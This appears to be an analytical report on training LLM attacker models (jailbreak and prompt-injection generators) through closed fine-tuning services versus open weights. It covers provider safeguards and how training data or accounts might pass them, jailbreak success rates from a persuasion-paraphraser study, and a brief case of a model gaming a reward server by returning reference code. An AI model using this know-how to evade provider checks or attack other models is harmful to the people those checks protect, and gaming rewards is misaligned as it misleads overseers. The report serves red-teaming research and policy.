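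Direct training also requires the attacker's developer to see whether the attack worked. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains an attacker on AgentDojo and bases its reward on whether the agent carried out the planted instruction and whether it still completed the user's task. The second signal is useful because an agent that drops the user's task may arouse suspicion. But, as the paper acknowledges, attackers can normally observe that signal only in an environment they control. Someone who plants text on a web page will not see what a stranger's agent did for its user. They would have to train in a replica, and the attack might not transfer to the real product, whose tools and instructions may differ.

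Account monitoring should be a greater obstacle to direct training than to transfer. A transfer test like AdvPrompter's sends about a thousand suspicious prompts, while RL-Hammer sends nearly a hundred thousand, many of them variations on the same attack. Yin and colleagues used public services and say they followed the terms of use, so their work does not show how long a hostile customer could train before the provider noticed. The provider can then close the account and end the training, but the customer keeps the partly trained attacker, whose weights are on their own machine.

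## What closed fine-tuning services allow and what they filter

If a customer trained an attacker through a closed fine-tuning service, the provider would keep the weights. The customer uploads data and, for one method, a scoring rule. The provider runs the training on its own machines and returns the name of a new model, which the customer can call over the internet.

OpenAI documents its service in detail, although it is closing it. Microsoft also trains OpenAI's models for its own customers.

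### Supervised and preference fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the methods and the models they could be used on in August 2026.

| Method | What the customer supplies | Models that the customer can train |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Prompts with the desired replies | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano; GPT-4o for images |
| Preference (DPO) | Prompts, each with a better and a worse reply | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
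| Reinforcement | Prompts and a grader | o4-mini |

All of these models date from April 2025 or earlier. OpenAI never opened this service to GPT-5 or its successors.

A supervised job needs at least ten examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 good ones and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The service saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. Customers can also fine-tune a model that an earlier job produced. OpenAI suggests collecting good replies from a large model and training a smaller one to imitate them. The replies have to exist before training starts, as the successful suffixes did for AmpleGCG.

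Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons. In its standard form, the loss for a prompt x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

L = − log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), π is the model in training and π_ref is the model as it was at the start. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss is then 0.63. A larger β makes the loss fall sooner, so the model has less reason to keep moving away from its starting point.

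Microsoft recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which are easier to compare than to score. According to InfoQ (2025), OpenAI limits DPO to text. The customer has to supply both the preferred and the rejected reply to each prompt, so DPO does not search for new replies.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning is the only one of these methods in which the model learns from replies it writes during training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* allows up to 50,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. The customer defines a grader that scores each reply. The platform samples several replies to each prompt, grades them and applies a policy-gradient update. It repeats this until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

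OpenAI published the log of one step from a real job. Judging by the token counts, the model wrote about 500 replies, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning before each. GPT-4o graded the replies. The step took just over 12 minutes. Writing the replies took about four minutes, updating the weights took seven, and testing on validation prompts took most of the rest. The job had 20 steps, so if the others were similar, GPT-4o graded about 10,000 replies in four hours.

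OpenAI warns customers that the method cannot help if the model always fails or always succeeds at the task, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores. OpenAI also advises against tasks that a model can get right by guessing, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning.

### What a grader can compute

OpenAI's *Graders* describes five types.

| Grader | Where the score comes from |
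|---|---|
| String check | Whether the reply equals or contains a given text (1 or 0) |
| Text similarity | How much the reply overlaps with a reference text |
| Model | An OpenAI model that reads the reply and the customer's instructions |
| Python | Code that the customer uploads |
| Combined | A formula that uses the scores of other graders |

In OpenAI's worked example, o4-mini learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. It has to say whether the policy covers the question ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and explain why. A string check scores the label, GPT-4o scores the explanation between 0 and 1, and a combined grader averages the two. An explanation scored at 0.75 gives a total of 0.875 if the label is correct and 0.375 if it is wrong.

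A Python grader receives the reply and any data the customer stored with the prompt, such as a reference answer. It can, for example, check whether code has the right structure or penalise long replies. It can run for up to two minutes, with 2 GB of memory and a fixed set of software packages. It has no network access, so it cannot send the reply to another model and score that model's response.

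A model grader uses another model, but only one from a list of nine OpenAI models. The newest are o3, o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 family. A developer commenting on *Fine-tuning updates*, OpenAI's 2025 launch post for the method, asked to use models running on his own server. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, ruled this out for now but said that customers could use their own fine-tuned OpenAI models as graders. The later list of nine does not mention fine-tuned versions.

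A smaller limitation is that the text-similarity grader can compare embeddings by cosine similarity only for evaluating models, not for training them. Most novelty rewards for attackers use this measure.

### Graders on the customer's own server

An attacker's reward usually depends on the target's reply, so it matters whether the grader can query a model that the fine-tuning provider does not run. Two services allow this, but neither is open to everyone.

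Microsoft has an endpoint grader, which sends each reply to a web address the customer chooses and gets a score back. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed it as a private preview in June 2026, with no published instructions. Microsoft's Python grader, like OpenAI's, has no network access.

OpenAI's version is part of Agent RFT, a form of reinforcement fine-tuning for models that use tools. Hang and Zhou (2025), both on OpenAI's fine-tuning team, describe it in *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning*. During training, the model calls tools that the customer hosts on the public internet. When the model finishes a task, OpenAI sends the final answer to a reward server, which the customer also hosts. Every tool call includes an identifier for the attempt, so the customer can grade the answer together with the steps that led to it. According to Hang and Zhou, OpenAI had never before let models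 interact with the outside world during training.

Customers arrange Agent RFT through an OpenAI account director, so they cannot start a job anonymously. They also have to build a good deal themselves. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, for example, ran a separate virtual machine for each attempt so that commands in one could not affect another. The model's score for choosing the right files to edit rose by five points after training on about 100 examples and by ten points after 1,000.

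A custom reward server is as easy to exploit as any other judge. One customer trained GPT-5 to write fast code for graphics processors, and the model found seven ways to score well without doing so, such as returning the reference code. The customer discovered them by reading the model's attempts, then added a second model that gave such answers a zero and a program that checked whether the new code was used.

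Hang recommends giving partial credit rather than rewarding only success, and OpenAI gives the same advice in its guide to graders. But Cosine, one of the customers in the talk, found that partial credit led its coding agent to work on style and tone. Cosine got better results by rewarding only code that passed the tests, though it then had to sample more attempts per update so that at least some earned a reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues got mixed results with partial scores.

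### What the customer cannot see or change

When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI returns the model's name but not its weights. The platform also computes and applies the gradients, so the customer never handles them.

The customer sees the average reward on training and validation prompts, the score from each grader, the amount of reasoning the model uses and any grading errors. OpenAI recommends following the validation reward, because the training reward can jump around as each step uses different prompts. Microsoft says a growing gap between the two rewards can be a sign that the model is exploiting the grader. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation rewards. The customer can also pause a job, test the model and resume.

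There are few ways to change the training itself. Besides the settings it shares with supervised jobs, Microsoft offers four for reinforcement fine-tuning:

- how often to evaluate the model
- how many samples to use in each evaluation
- how much computation to spend on exploring different replies
- how much the model should reason

None of these changes the KL penalty or the formula for the advantages. Wen and colleagues removed the KL penalty for RL-Hammer, and Hu and colleagues replaced the advantage formula for Red-TTT. Both groups could do this because they ran the training code themselves. A customer of a closed service can change what the model is rewarded for, but not how the provider uses that reward to update the model.

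### Safeguards before, during and after training

OpenAI can check a fine-tuning project at several points, starting with access to the service. When reinforcement fine-tuning launched, OpenAI offered it only to organisations that had verified their identity, and one developer in the launch thread complained that this meant handing over a government ID. OpenAI also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their training data with it.

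OpenAI's policies apply throughout. An organisation whose suspicious activity violates them may get errors, lose access to some models or have its account blocked, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. OpenAI makes exceptions for some professionals through special programmes. One covers the life sciences. Another, Daybreak, has offered approved defenders models for penetration testing and red teaming since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. "Red teaming" here seems to have its older meaning of attacking computer systems with the owner's permission. Daybreak lets customers use models OpenAI has trained for this work, but the announcement does not mention letting them train their own.

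Next, when a customer starts a job, OpenAI's software screens the training and test files before training begins. A file that passes can be reused without another wait. The guides do not explain what the software looks for. In a supervised job, it can examine the replies the model will learn, but in a reinforcement job those replies do not exist yet, so OpenAI has to rely on later checks to find out what the model has learned to write.

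OpenAI's main check is a test of the finished model in 13 categories of harmful content, including threats, hate, sexual content, violence, instructions for self-harm, sensitive data and advice on how to commit illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of its replies fail. It tells the customer which categories the model failed, so that a customer with no harmful purpose can correct the training data. A model from a paused job also goes through safety screening before the customer can use it.

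No category specifically covers attacks on other AI systems, although a prompt asking for something harmful could fall under several. OpenAI's guides don't give the thresholds or the share of harmless projects that the checks stop by mistake. A legitimate red team would therefore struggle to predict whether OpenAI would let it use the model it had paid to train.

After deployment, OpenAI monitors how customers use its models. For GPT-5 and later models, it classifies requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning by email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the customer labels each request with an identifier for the user who sent it. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

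This procedure may do little to restrain a fine-tuned attacker, because OpenAI describes it for GPT-5 onwards and the models in its self-serve fine-tuning service are older. The individual blocks are also currently aimed at risky biology and chemistry. OpenAI can still restrict or close the accounts of people who use the older models, but the guide does not explain how the company looks for misuse of them.

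### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing the self-serve service in stages. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as of August 2026, and from the list of shutdowns it published in November.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start a job |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start one |
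| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, with their fine-tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start a job |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

By mid-November, o4-mini was no longer listed among the models due to be shut down, which suggests that OpenAI retired it on schedule. It was the only model that customers could train with reinforcement learning without a special arrangement. If it has been retired, self-serve customers can still use supervised and preference fine-tuning until January, but they can no longer use reinforcement learning, the only one of the three methods in which a model learns from its own attempts.

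Those last jobs will be of little use. OpenAI promised in May that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. In October it announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, so a model fine-tuned on the last possible day will work for about eight days. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule, but it gave three. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running by paying for dedicated capacity.

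The nine models that could serve as graders are also being shut down. Four had shutdown dates in October, o3's is 11 December, and the other four end on 14 January.

The announcement gives no reason for the closure, so we can't assume it was a response to misuse. OpenAI does not seem to be preparing a replacement. It released the GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models between late June and late November 2026, but its changelog for those months lists no new fine-tuning option. GPT-6 Astra also limits what outsiders can do, because it does not return the word probabilities that a grey-box attacker such as AdvPrompter needs from its target.

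The timetable covers only the self-serve service. Agent RFT is not on it and may continue for selected customers. But several customers described in Hang and Zhou's talk trained GPT-5, which OpenAI plans to shut down, along with its fine-tuned versions, on 11 December 2026.

### What Microsoft still offers

Microsoft sets its own schedule for the OpenAI models it hosts. In February 2026, it told customers that anyone who started fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini by the end of March could continue. Microsoft promised to keep GPT-4o training available until at least the end of September 2026 and to keep the resulting models running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI will.

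Microsoft also offers broader reinforcement fine-tuning than OpenAI's self-serve platform. In April, Microsoft (2026) made o4-mini training available from more than 13 of its data-centre regions and added the GPT-4.1 models as graders. In May, it announced general availability of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, although customers still need an invitation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is several generations old, but it is the newest closed model that either company lists for training in its published material.

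Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once training and grading have cost a total of $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further spending limit.

### Hosted training of open weights

Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for models whose weights are public. A preview in its Foundry service includes Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, the open OpenAI model that Ntais used to develop his attacker. Microsoft promises the same simple process as for OpenAI's closed models, so customers don't have to set up GPUs or training software.

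A customer of such a service depends on the host while the job runs, but the host cannot withdraw the starting weights. If Microsoft dropped one of these models or turned down a project, the customer could download the same weights and train them elsewhere. A customer who had built a project on GPT-4.1 would instead have to start again with a different model.

Developers who rent GPUs and run their own training code have more control than those who use a managed service. They can choose the loss, compute the reward from any target they can query, and keep the trained weights. This doesn't require much hardware, as two A100s were enough for AdvPrompter.

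## Whether a closed fine-tuning service could replace open weights

A closed fine-tuning service can replace open weights for an attacker model trained on a fixed set of examples, provided that the examples and the trained model pass the provider's checks. Most of the stronger attackers need replies from a target model during training, which closed services support only by special arrangement, if at all.

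Developers without GPUs can train open weights on someone else's machines, so they don't have to use a closed service. Microsoft's Foundry preview makes this as simple as training a closed model. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the customer more control by offering each step of training as a separate function.

1. Tinker generates eight prompts from the attacker.
2. The customer's own program sends the prompts to the target, collects the replies and gets scores from a judge.
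3. The program turns the scores into advantages, using any formula the customer likes.
4. Tinker computes the gradients and updates the attacker's LoRA adapter.

The target and the judge can run anywhere, and the customer can download the trained weights. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, but AdvPrompter, RL-Hammer and Red-TTT all used adapters too. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, the service has built-in losses for supervised training and policy gradients, and accepts any other differentiable loss, though this requires an extra pass through the model. Fireworks AI also lets customers write their own training objective in Python.

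### Method by method

The table compares a closed service with hosted training of this kind and with a developer's own hardware. It covers what is technically possible, but a host's terms may still rule out some projects.

| Method | What the training needs | Closed service | Hosted open weights | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on a fixed set of attacks | A file of goals and successful attacks | Yes, if the file and the finished model pass the checks | Yes | Yes |
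| AdvPrompter's alternation | Word probabilities from attacker and target, and hundreds of small updates | Only a coarse version, as a series of jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a live target | A score for the target's reply to each new prompt | Only by special arrangement | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty rewards with a memory | A growing record of past prompts, and sometimes a different loss | The reward by special arrangement, the loss not at all | Yes | Yes |
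| Co-training | Two models whose rewards depend on each other | Only in long, separate rounds, by special arrangement | Yes, if both models are open | Yes, if both models are open |
| Weight updates during an attack | An update every few prompts and a new adapter for each goal | No | Yes | Yes |

AdvPrompter went through 312 goals ten times in batches of eight, for a total of 390 rounds of searching and updating. Training took 972 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per round. On a closed service, every round would be a separate job with a new training file, and OpenAI screens each new file before training starts. Fewer, larger rounds might be practical, since ADV-LLM needed only five. The search would still need word probabilities from the target model, and AdvPrompter's search also needs them from the attacker model.

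The main obstacle for reinforcement learning is that graders on the self-serve platforms can't send the attacker's prompt to an outside target. They could score only the prompt itself, as in Red-Bandit's training, not whether it works. Microsoft's endpoint grader and OpenAI's Agent RFT could pass the prompt to a target, but only for customers the companies accept.

A novelty reward also needs a record of what the attacker has already written. OpenAI's Python grader receives one reply and the data stored with its prompt, so it could compare the reply with a fixed list of old attacks but not with the latest ones from the same training run. A customer's own reward server could keep that record.

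The developer may also need to change how the record works. *DiveR-CT* (2024), another method for training varied attackers, reports that existing rewards for new meanings encourage variety at first but become less effective as training goes on. One possible reason is that they use a prompt's average similarity to everything in the record. If the record holds 40,000 prompts and a new prompt has an average similarity of 0.200 to them, repeating that prompt 100 times raises the average only to about 0.202, so the attacker loses almost no reward. Using the highest similarity instead, as Beutel and colleagues do, would penalise the first repeat in full.

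Some diversity methods change the loss as well as the reward. The entropy bonus of Hong and colleagues and the GFlowNet loss of Lee and colleagues both depend on the attacker's probability of writing each prompt. A closed service's grader doesn't receive that probability, and the customer can't change how the service computes the training update. Tinker supports custom losses that can include the probability.

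Co-training an attacker and a target might work through a closed service if the rounds are long. Active Attacks, which updates the target and restarts with a fresh attacker each round, needed only about five rounds. A customer with special access could run these as a series of fine-tuning jobs. Open weights are limited here too, because an outsider can train an open attacker against GPT-5.6, but only OpenAI can update GPT-5.6 in response.

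Red-TTT is the worst fit for a closed service. It updates the attacker 15 times for each goal. In the job log that OpenAI published, one step took 12 minutes, and at that rate 15 steps would take three hours. That step handled about 500 long replies, so a batch of eight prompts should be faster. The service's fixed update rule is a more serious problem, because Red-TTT gained almost nothing when Hu and colleagues replaced their own advantage formula with GRPO's.

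### The persuasion paraphraser

University researchers have already trained an attacker through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeals and endorsements by an authority. They trained this "persuasive paraphraser" because existing models often refused to do the rewriting.

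The researchers ran two supervised fine-tuning jobs. The first used 120 examples written by GPT-4, three for each technique. All 120 were versions of the same harmful request, but the trained model could apply the techniques to other requests. It wrote 33,600 prompts for 42 requests, and 92.9% of its prompts used the intended technique correctly. The target was also GPT-3.5. For the second job, the researchers trained a new paraphraser on 230 of the prompts that had worked. This amounts to one round of AdvPrompter's searching and imitating, but with a much simpler search, in which the model wrote many prompts and the researchers kept the successes.

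The second paraphraser attacked five models with 50 requests from AdvBench. In each trial, it tried the 40 techniques one after another until one worked. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only those with its highest harmfulness score counted as successes.

| Target | Paraphraser, 3 trials | Paraphraser, 10 trials | PAIR, similar budget to 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 68% | 92% | 30% |
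| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | – | 4% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 4% |

Ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request, so the reported success rates of 92 to 94% measure whether any of up to 400 attempts succeeds (ASR@400). Each of the two 0% results represents 6,000 failed prompts. Training on successes against GPT-3.5 produced an attacker that also worked on GPT-4 and Llama-2, but not on a family of models with different safety training.

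The paraphraser had the list of techniques as well as the fine-tuning, so comparing it with PAIR, which prompts an ordinary model to attack, doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. Zeng and colleagues say that anyone with a model that doesn't refuse might be able to skip the training. If they are right, fine-tuning mattered mainly because it got a model to do the task at all.

No one can repeat the experiment in its original form. OpenAI retired the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which the experiment used as a target, in September 2024 and ended new fine-tuning of it. OpenAI scheduled the remaining fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and the experiment's version of GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026.

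An existing customer could still run a similar job in principle, because existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until early January. The file of successful jailbreaks and the trained model would both have to pass OpenAI's checks, and it is hard to predict whether they would. Training on open weights avoids this uncertainty. Ntais did a similar job that way, training a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on 529 pairs of requests and rewrites.

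### Arguments for using a closed service

The paraphraser is the best evidence that a closed service can be enough. Training it took at most a few hundred examples and the service's default settings, and the researchers didn't need to write any training code. That may be all a company needs to test its own chatbot against known styles of attack.

A closed service may also offer a more capable starting model. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, at least when they were only prompted, not trained. But the models customers can train are several generations behind the provider's best. General ability also matters less after training, as Yin and colleagues showed with a small attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra.

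Convenience is a weaker argument for a closed service than it used to be, because Tinker also spares customers from buying or renting hardware. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reports that teams at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the nonprofit Redwood Research had already completed projects with it, so it seems practical for outside researchers.

The closed service's restrictions can be an advantage. The customer never receives the weights, so it can't leak them. If someone misuses the attacker model, the provider can find the account and shut the model down. A bank that wants to test its customer-service agent might prefer this to storing a trained attacker on its own machines.

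### Arguments against

An attacker model must be trained on the kind of harmful content that a fine-tuning provider screens for, and the provider cannot easily tell from the data what the training is for. Zeng and colleagues, for example, also built a defence that summarises a persuasive prompt to recover the plain request behind it. They fine-tuned another GPT-3.5 model for this on the same kind of data, pairing harmful requests with their persuasive versions, and added harmless examples. The defence reduced the paraphraser's success against GPT-4 from 92% to 2%, but it also made GPT-4's ordinary answers noticeably worse. A filter that rejects jailbreak prompts in training data could block this defence as well as the attacker.

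Such filters are fallible, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that no existing safeguard could guarantee that customers would not make a model harmful. But a legitimate red team still can't plan a project around a filter missing its data.

Contract terms are a further risk, and open weights can have them too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models and any modified versions, including copies on the user's own hardware. It prohibits using them to create malicious materials or anything that could interfere with the intended operation of a computer system. That wording might well cover a test prompt injection, and the policy has no general exception for red teaming, though the company can agree to other terms in writing. The company can object to a violation, but unlike a closed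 service's provider, it can't cut off access to a model that someone has downloaded. A red team can also choose another open model with a different licence.

The fixed training objective matters most for research on new methods. RL-Hammer and Red-TTT, for example, depended on changes to the training update that a closed service doesn't allow.

Results from a closed service are also hard to repeat. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, and Beutel and colleagues found their method sensitive to the design of the reward, so a reliable result takes several runs. If the provider has retired the starting model, nobody else can add more runs. Nguyen and colleagues could still test Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 in 2026, three years after those models came out, because anyone can keep a copy.

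Open weights keep the attacker available, but the provider of a closed target can still withdraw it. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 Turbo, the target in Beutel and colleagues' experiments, for shutdown on the same October day as the older GPT-4. After the shutdown, a researcher who still had the attacker could run it against a newer model but could not check the original success rates.

### The same training inside OpenAI

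None of these obstacles applies to the company that owns the weights. Like the paraphraser, Beutel and colleagues' attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and attacked a version of GPT-4. But Beutel and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could start from a model without safety training, score live replies from GPT-4 Turbo, and multiply up to four rewards together. Zeng and colleagues, who were customers, uploaded a file of examples and accepted the default settings.

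OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how the company uses one model in-house to generate examples of illicit advice that ChatGPT should refuse to give, and trains a separate model to trick ChatGPT into giving it. A customer who wanted to train the same attacker through OpenAI's fine-tuning service would have to pass checks designed to stop models from helping with illicit acts.

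GPT-Red extends this advantage to a method that customers can't reproduce. OpenAI trained the attacker and a group of defenders together, then used the attacks to train a product. It could do this because it controlled all these models, whose weights are closed to the public.

A company can reasonably trust its own staff with training that it restricts for outsiders, since it knows what its staff intend and where the weights are kept. But the company selling a model then has far better tools for finding the model's failures than anyone who might want to check the company's claims.

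### Whether to release an attacker

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that hostile users can't access its malicious skills. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers the model too dangerous for anyone else to use.

The case for secrecy is stronger because attacks can transfer between models. OpenAI could train GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red before anyone outside had access to the attacker, but other companies have not had that chance. Yin and colleagues' attacker trained only on OpenAI models and still succeeded against models from Meta and Google, so a published GPT-Red might well break products whose developers had never seen its attacks. OpenAI also could not recall the copies after publication.

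Delaying publication until developers have fixed their systems would help less here than with ordinary software flaws. Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and note that the prompts in their paper may have stopped working as a result. But an attacker model can write new prompts after the old ones fail, and its owner can resume its training.

However, outside researchers need to be able to check a company's claims. For instance, GPT-5.6-Sol appears to resist GPT-Red far better than it resists Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker. To find out why, an independent team would have to run both attackers on the same scenarios with the same judge. OpenAI has published an example of GPT-5.1 following a GPT-Red injection that GPT-5.6 ignores, but that isn't enough to confirm a failure rate.

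Much of the disagreement is about how much a release would add to what outsiders can already build. Zeng and colleagues published their list of techniques and their method, but withheld their paraphraser because it would make persuasion easy for people who lack the skill to write persuasive prompts in large numbers. Since 230 examples were enough to train the paraphraser, withholding the examples probably does as much to prevent copies as withholding the weights.

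Few outsiders could afford to train a model like GPT-Red, so publishing its weights would give hostile users an ability they lack. It would also help independent testers the most. Both effects are smaller for a small attacker model with a published recipe, such as RL-Hammer. Capable hostile users could retrain it anyway, while a published copy would let researchers run exactly the same test. The argument for release is therefore much stronger for small attacker models than for GPT-Red.

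Researchers can also publish part of the system. Beutel and colleagues released code for generating goals and their scoring rules, which helps others build a comparable test without giving them a trained attacker, but does not let them check the original attacker's results.

### Vetted access

One compromise is to give approved researchers access that the public does not get. Researchers can apply to Zeng and colleagues for their jailbreak data, and only approved researchers get the details of the fine-tuning. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already gives approved defenders special models for testing computer systems, and a similar programme could cover attacks on language models.

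In one version, the provider would open its fine-tuning service to red teams. It would check who each team is and what it plans to test, then relax the filters that would block the team's data and connect the training to an outside target. Agent RFT already has the technical parts and requires customers to go through an account director. OpenAI also granted Zeng and colleagues research credits for its services, which is some precedent for supporting this kind of work, although the paper doesn't indicate whether OpenAI reviewed the fine-tuning in advance.

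Another version would let researchers use a finished attacker without receiving its weights. They would submit a target and a set of scenarios, and OpenAI would run GPT-Red on them. If OpenAI returned every successful prompt, researchers could collect enough examples to train an imitation, since Zeng and colleagues needed 230 and Ntais 529. The imitation would probably be weaker than GPT-Red, but it would be outside OpenAI's control. If OpenAI returned only a success rate, researchers couldn't tell whether the judge scored the attacks correctly. Letting them read a random sample of attacks and replies on OpenAI's own machines would reduce both problems.

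Either version would leave the provider in control of the test. It could refuse access to a critic or a competitor, or replace the attacker model between two studies. For the results to count as independent, someone other than the provider would have to choose the researchers, and the researchers would need the right to publish without the provider's approval. The provider would also have to keep the same versions of the attacker and target models available long enough for another team to repeat the work.

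Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers pay more attention to how people use models than to whether the weights are open or closed. Vetted access fits that advice, because the provider reviews each project instead of banning a kind of training. But it works only if a provider agrees to take part. A team that wants to test a company's newest model without asking the company still needs an attacker model whose weights it controls.
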